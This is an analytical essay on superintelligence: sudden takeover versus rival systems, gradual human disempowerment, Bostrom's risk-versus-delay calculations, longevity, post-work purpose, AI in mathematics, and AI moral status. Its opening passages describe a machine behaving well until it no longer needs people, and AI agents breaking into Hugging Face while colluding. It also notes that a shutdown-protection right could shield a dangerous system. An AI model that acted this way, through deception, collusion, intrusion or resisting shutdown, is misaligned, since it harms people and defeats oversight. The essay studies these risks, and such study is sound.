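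Today's AI systems still fail at some tasks and need people to step in, which probably limits the harm they could do on their own. This protection will weaken as the systems improve. Chan and colleagues report that recent systems have become harder to oversee, and that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI. Developers will need safeguards that work against a capable system, or much better evidence that their systems will not try to cause harm.

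The best objection to a sudden takeover is that the first superintelligence may have rivals. If the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes years, rather than the days Bostrom thought possible, several companies will probably have systems of similar ability. If one escaped, people could use the others to find and stop it. This works only if the other systems are trustworthy. Companies train their models in similar ways, so several might have the same fault. The systems might also cooperate with each other, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did when they were supposed to be working separately.

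A machine would also depend on people for some time, because its computers need electricity, repairs and replacement chips. If it killed the workers who provide these, it would soon stop running, so it would have to keep people working, willingly or not, until robots could replace them. That would give people more time to respond, though the machine might wait, behaving well until it no longer needed them.

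### Gradual loss of control

People could also lose control without any machine trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen as AI takes over more of the work and thinking in the economy, culture and government. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because the systems need them. A factory needs workers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a newspaper needs writers and readers.

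Suppose a company finds that its AI sets prices better than its managers do. It lets the AI set them, and its competitors do the same to avoid losing customers. Later the AI also chooses suppliers and staff. Meanwhile, a tax office uses AI to select audits, and a ministry uses it to draft regulations. Each decision may be sensible, and somebody could reverse any one of them. But after twenty years, the officials who are supposed to supervise the AI may never have done the work themselves, and may be unable to judge it without using another AI.

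Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how this dependence could reinforce itself. When AI systems set the pace, people need more AI to keep up. They lose the skills to do without it, and switching it off becomes more and more disruptive. A country that removed AI from its armed forces would be unable to defend itself against one that kept it. In this account, people lose control without anyone seizing power, and taking it back would do them too much harm.

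*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore their influence. People disempowered in this way might still be numerous and prosperous. This suggests testing any important use of AI by asking whether a court or legislature could overturn the AI's decision and make the change last, without causing a disaster. A government could also require banks and power companies to practise running without AI for one day each year, to see whether they still can.

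In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for leaving out resistance. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. People notice what is happening to their societies, and they form movements, go on strike and demand new laws. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through. For example, Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, although they still worked and the country needed electricity.

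People's ability to resist is the best answer to the claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but it depends partly on the kinds of influence they would be losing. Workers can win a strike when their employer needs them, and civil servants can refuse orders effectively when nobody else can do their jobs. People therefore have more power to set limits now than they would after machines had replaced most of them. Competition also makes refusal riskier. Germany could close its nuclear plants and buy electricity from its neighbours, but a country that gave up military AI could not safely rely on its rivals to give it up too.

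Jedlička does not expect resistance to be peaceful or always successful. He compares the expectation of advanced AI to a rumour that a bank is about to fail, which can ruin a sound bank because customers rush to withdraw their money. People who expect machines to take their jobs and power may act long before the machines can take either. He calls such a break in social life a "social singularity" and thinks some of the most serious disruption could come from it, not only from the technology. It might lead to sensible laws while people still have the power to enforce them, or to a conflict in which each side turns to AI for help.

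## Longer lives, human purpose and the standing of machines

Even if people keep control of superintelligence and share its benefits, it could change how long they live and what gives their lives purpose. They would also have to decide whether the machines have interests that count morally. Bostrom has written about all three subjects, and in 2026 he calculated how much risk the prospect of longer life might justify.

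### Medicine and aging

Curing every cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy in a rich country, because most of the people it saved would soon die of something else. Slowing or reversing aging would add much more, since the risk of dying from most diseases rises steeply with age. Bostrom expects superintelligence to develop such treatments, including ways to regrow the neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease and to destroy tumours without the side effects of chemotherapy.

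Medical nanotechnology offers a more ambitious version of the same hope. *Nanomedicine* (1999), by Robert Freitas, describes machines small enough to travel through the blood and repair the body from inside. In 1997 Bostrom wrote that strong nanotechnology might revive people frozen by cryonics organisations such as Alcor.

Nobody can build such machines, but treatments for aging may not require them. Drugs, gene therapy or replacement cells might achieve much of the same effect, so longer life depends less on assemblers than some other items on Bostrom's list do. Testing would still be slow, because researchers would have to follow healthy 40-year-olds for decades to show that a drug made them live longer, unless they found an early measure, such as a blood test, that reliably predicted lifespan.

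### How much risk longer life could justify

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Refusing the surgery doesn't make the patient safe. Likewise, about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence. The comparison covers only the interests of people alive now.

In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. A failure would kill everyone at once. If the chance of failure is x, building superintelligence immediately raises average life expectancy as long as

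(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below about 97% would be worth taking.

That limit depends on the size of the gain. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%. But it would still be high if the medicine were doubtful. If success had only a 10% chance of bringing the 1,400 years and otherwise added nothing, life expectancy after success would average 176 years, and the limit would be 77%.

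A small chance of an enormous gain accounts for most of the average, which is a good reason not to decide by the average alone. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Some of his later models therefore give each additional year less weight the longer a life already is.

People could also build superintelligence later, after more work on safety. Bostrom's basic formula for the best delay, in years, is

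t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after success (2.5% and 0.07%). If the result is negative, the best delay is zero. Roughly speaking, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die during that year.

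*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

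The reductions are relative, so a 10% reduction lowers a 50% risk to 45% in the first year. Very slow progress often favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, while very fast progress favours a short delay because the risk soon becomes small.

Expert estimates of the risk vary enough to support almost any row or column of the table. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites surveys with medians of 5% to 10%, a forecast of 25% and another estimate of 75%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives no delay for the surveys, almost three years for the forecast and about 13 years for the highest estimate. The comparison is rough because these figures cover different events and periods. But it shows that the best delay can be long even when the risk is far below the 97% limit, so the limit does little to determine how long to wait.

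Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety work goes fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study that system directly. The resulting advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

But the pause would come when competition is fiercest. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause alone for a year without losing its lead. He also warns that a badly designed pause could become permanent or push the work into secret or military programmes. He says the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

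### Future people and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects most strongly to what Bostrom left out, beginning with future generations. Suppose a ten-year delay would lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. At today's rate, about 620 million people would die during the delay, and superintelligence might have saved most of them. One per cent of the 8 billion people now alive is 80 million, so on average they would lose by waiting. But if another 100 billion people would be born if humanity survives, one per cent of them is a billion, which outweighs the deaths during the delay.

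Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified if they made humanity's survival more likely. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not defend concern for existing people alone as the correct view, or as his own view all things considered, but regards it as one component of a more plausible view. This component was not new to him, since *Superintelligence 27*, another part of the reading guide to his 2014 book, already notes that concern for people now alive favours speed.

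Existing people also differ in how soon they would want superintelligence launched. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with eight years to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to hurry. Many people also care about their grandchildren, their parents or the survival of humanity, which a count of their own years of life largely leaves out.

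Haggstrom therefore thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a patient decides about her own operation, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. People who never agreed to a delay would also die because of it, so the need for consent doesn't automatically favour waiting. But unlike extinction, a delay leaves survivors who can change their minds.

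One reader complained that Bostrom had treated other ways of extending life as a side issue. Another thought cryonics was a better bet than superintelligence. Bostrom agreed in reply that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. If AI systems well short of superintelligence could find good treatments for aging, people would have much less reason to risk building anything more powerful.

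### Baby-talk and *Deep Utopia*

Moravec wrote in 1988 that long life would lose much of its point if people spent it "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while the machines explained their discoveries in baby-talk. Bostrom quoted the passage in 1997. He asked whether people might keep up by moving their minds into computers and adding memory, or whether this would change them so much that they would no longer feel human.

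Most people already live with discoveries they can't understand. Few could explain quantum mechanics, but hardly anyone finds life pointless because of it. Moravec's worry is more serious for people whose lives centre on making discoveries, and for anyone who needs to feel useful.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes that superintelligence arrives safely and that people use it well. Bostrom distinguishes "shallow redundancy", in which machines do all the jobs, from "deep redundancy", in which even leisure loses its practical point. A retired person today still has to exercise to stay fit and study to learn Spanish. In his imagined world, tiny machines could keep her fit while she slept, and brain editing could give her the language without lessons. The *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains that in this "post-instrumental" society,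 AI could do almost anything better than people, including their personal enrichment.

Bostrom answers that much of value would survive. People could feel great pleasure and have rich experiences, such as appreciating a great painting. They could also do things for their own sake and set themselves goals that require their own effort. A golfer, for example, has to hit the ball into the hole, because carrying it there wouldn't be playing golf. Other people and shared traditions would supply further purposes. If a man wants his daughter to sing at his birthday party, a machine with a better voice couldn't take her place.

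The history of chess supports the claim about games. Computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, yet millions of people still play one another. Kirkus Reviews highlights Bostrom's similar observation that more people cheer a soccer goal than the eradication of a disease. But a game is a poor replacement for some kinds of work. A doctor may value her job because her patients would be worse off without her, and an artificial goal can't give her that.

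People who could redesign their own feelings could switch on a sense of achievement, so they would have little reason to practise the piano for ten years. Bostrom described the same problem in an "autopotent" machine, which could reward itself without solving its physics problem, and proposed giving it a goal outside its own feelings. This would partly work for people. A woman who wanted to play well, and not just to feel like a pianist, would still have to acquire the skill. But if brain editing could supply it in an afternoon, she would have little reason to practise unless she also wanted the practice itself.

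Calum Chace, who writes about AI, finds a completely solved world implausible because every solution so far has revealed new problems. That may continue, but new problems would give people useful work only if machines couldn't do some of that work better. Haggstrom suspects that most readers will find Bostrom's scenarios repellent. That reaction is some evidence of what people value now, but weaker evidence of what they would value if they grew up in such a world.

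The Spectator's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024) finds Bostrom's book imaginative but short of practical wisdom. Practical advice would matter most during the transition to his utopia. A fifty-year-old surgeon, for example, could lose her usefulness to machines long before anyone could offer her its pleasures.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians already face a version of this transition, because AI has begun to solve the most famous problems in their field. Tao (2026) reports in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration in September objecting to AI companies' use of unsolved problems as a benchmark. Cornelißen (2026), in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, quotes their central claim that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

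They reason that famous problems used to be good markers of progress because whoever solved one had usually found a new method, which other mathematicians could simplify, teach and apply elsewhere. If a company rushes to announce a machine's solution, nobody may have isolated the new ideas or credited the earlier work behind them. The declaration adds that teachers set problems largely to develop students' abilities, and a student who gets the answer from a machine can miss that training.

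Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding has practical value because people who lack it don't know what to ask. An engineer might ask whether a set of equations proves a bridge stable without realising that the equations leave out the wind. This practical reason may not last, since a good enough machine would point out the omission. Cohn also says that understanding the world is part of what makes life meaningful. That reason would still hold however much AI improved, because a machine can't understand something on a person's behalf.

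In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have long relied on results they haven't fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He expects machine proofs to add to mathematicians' tools, and compares skill at solving hard problems to the skill of finding longitude at sea, which GPS made unnecessary.

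The comparison with GPS works for people who only want the result. A sailor wants to know where the ship is and seldom cares how the position was found. Many mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, so a machine that only confirms it gives them less than they want.

M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich who wrote the other reply, agrees that understanding matters most but points out that universities have rewarded mathematicians for publishing results. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, the computational biologist Lior Pachter (2026) complains that mathematicians have not looked after students and ideas as well as the declaration implies. Both criticisms are compatible with the declaration's main claim and suggest that mathematicians could protect understanding partly by changing what they reward, without waiting for AI companies to change.

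*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) gives an example from before the current AI systems. David Bessis had left academia for a start-up when he announced on a conference slide what he considers his best theorem, and he never wrote out the proof. He had hoped a younger mathematician would do it, but by claiming the result he had removed the incentive for anyone else to do so. AI companies could have the same effect on a much larger scale if mathematicians keep giving most of the credit to whoever is first.

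The Navier–Stokes proof will be a useful test of Moravec's worry. If graduate students can learn its main ideas from a textbook in ten years, the machines will have added to human understanding. If specialists can say only that a computer has verified the proof, mathematicians will be closer to the position Moravec described, but without even the simplified explanations he imagined machines giving.

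### Persons and "slaves"

Bostrom's calculation about longer life leaves out the machines' own interests, which he set aside as too "arcane" for that paper. Much earlier, in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he wrote that machines with general intelligence might be "more appropriately viewed as persons than machines" because they could act on their own initiative and make their own plans. He added that if people controlled the machines' motives, the machines could become a class of highly capable "slaves", though he put the word in quotation marks and warned that it might mislead if the machines wanted only to serve.

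The warning is only partly reasonable. Human slavery involves forcing people to act against their own wishes, and a machine that wanted only to serve would have no such wishes. But force isn't the only thing wrong with slavery. If an owner could give a slave a drug that made him love his work, most people would think that drugging him was a further wrong on top of enslaving him.

The drugged slave had earlier wishes that the owner destroyed, whereas a machine might never have had wishes other than its current ones. Sheepdogs are a closer comparison, since breeders have produced dogs that love to herd. Few people consider herding cruel to the dog, but most think the farmer owes it food, rest and care. The comparison holds only if the machine can feel something, as a dog can, because using a machine that feels nothing wrongs nobody, however intelligent it is.

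Bostrom called the machines persons because of what they could do. He pointed out in his reply to critics that the article made no claim about whether they would be conscious. Fuller also emphasised ability, and thought machines' standing would probably depend on how they handled problems that had eluded people. He thought that solving familiar problems faster would not impress whoever decides who counts as a person. Bostrom answered that a machine modelled on the brain could use every method people use, so it would be at least as good as people at new problems.

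AI that isn't closely modelled on the brain has since solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. By Fuller's test, its claim to personhood should now be much stronger. Yet people have mainly argued about what the proofs mean for mathematics and who deserves the credit. This suggests that Fuller was wrong about what would persuade people. People have also never applied the test to each other, since they regard newborn babies as persons even though babies can't solve any problem that has eluded adults.

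Ability, consciousness and legal status can all come apart:

| | Can solve difficult problems | Is conscious | Is a person in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn baby | No | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Dog | A few | Very probably | No |
| Company | Yes, through its staff | Probably not | Yes, for many purposes |
| AI system in 2026 | Yes, in some fields | Unknown | No |

### The case for moral consideration

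The current case for taking the interests of digital minds seriously starts from uncertainty about consciousness. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or will have goals and plans of a kind that matters morally. They don't claim that any system is definitely conscious. They recommend that companies acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern.

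Part of the argument is that consciousness may depend on how a system processes information, not on what it is made of. Some philosophers and neuroscientists disagree and think consciousness needs a living body or a particular kind of biology. No experiment has settled the dispute. Asking a machine whether it is conscious doesn't help much, because language models have learned from human descriptions of feelings, and their developers can train them to affirm or deny having feelings.

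Copying a system increases the potential harm. If a company ran ten million copies and there were a 1% chance that each could suffer, the expected number of sufferers would be 100,000. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) therefore includes among its policy aims the prevention of "mind crime", the mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer. Like other arguments from small probabilities, the calculation is weak because nobody knows whether the right figure is 1% or one in a billion. It is a much better reason to take easy precautions, such as letting a system end an abusive conversation, than to stop useful work.

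### Rights and responsibility

On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Catholic World News reports the speech in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026).

His objection is strongest against making machines legally liable. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the people who could pay for the damage and prevent another break-in worked at OpenAI. Holding the agents liable instead would have punished software that owned nothing, and the company might have avoided paying for the damage.

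The objection is weaker against protecting machines from mistreatment. Many countries ban cruelty to dogs but hold owners responsible when their dogs bite someone. A government could likewise ban certain treatment of AI systems without making the systems liable for anything or letting them own property.

Other rights would cause trouble even if machines were conscious. If every copy of a system could vote, its owner could make a million more copies before an election. A right not to be switched off could prevent people from stopping a dangerous system. A legislature that wanted to protect conscious machines could instead require operators to keep a copy of any system they shut down, so they could restart it if that later proved safe.
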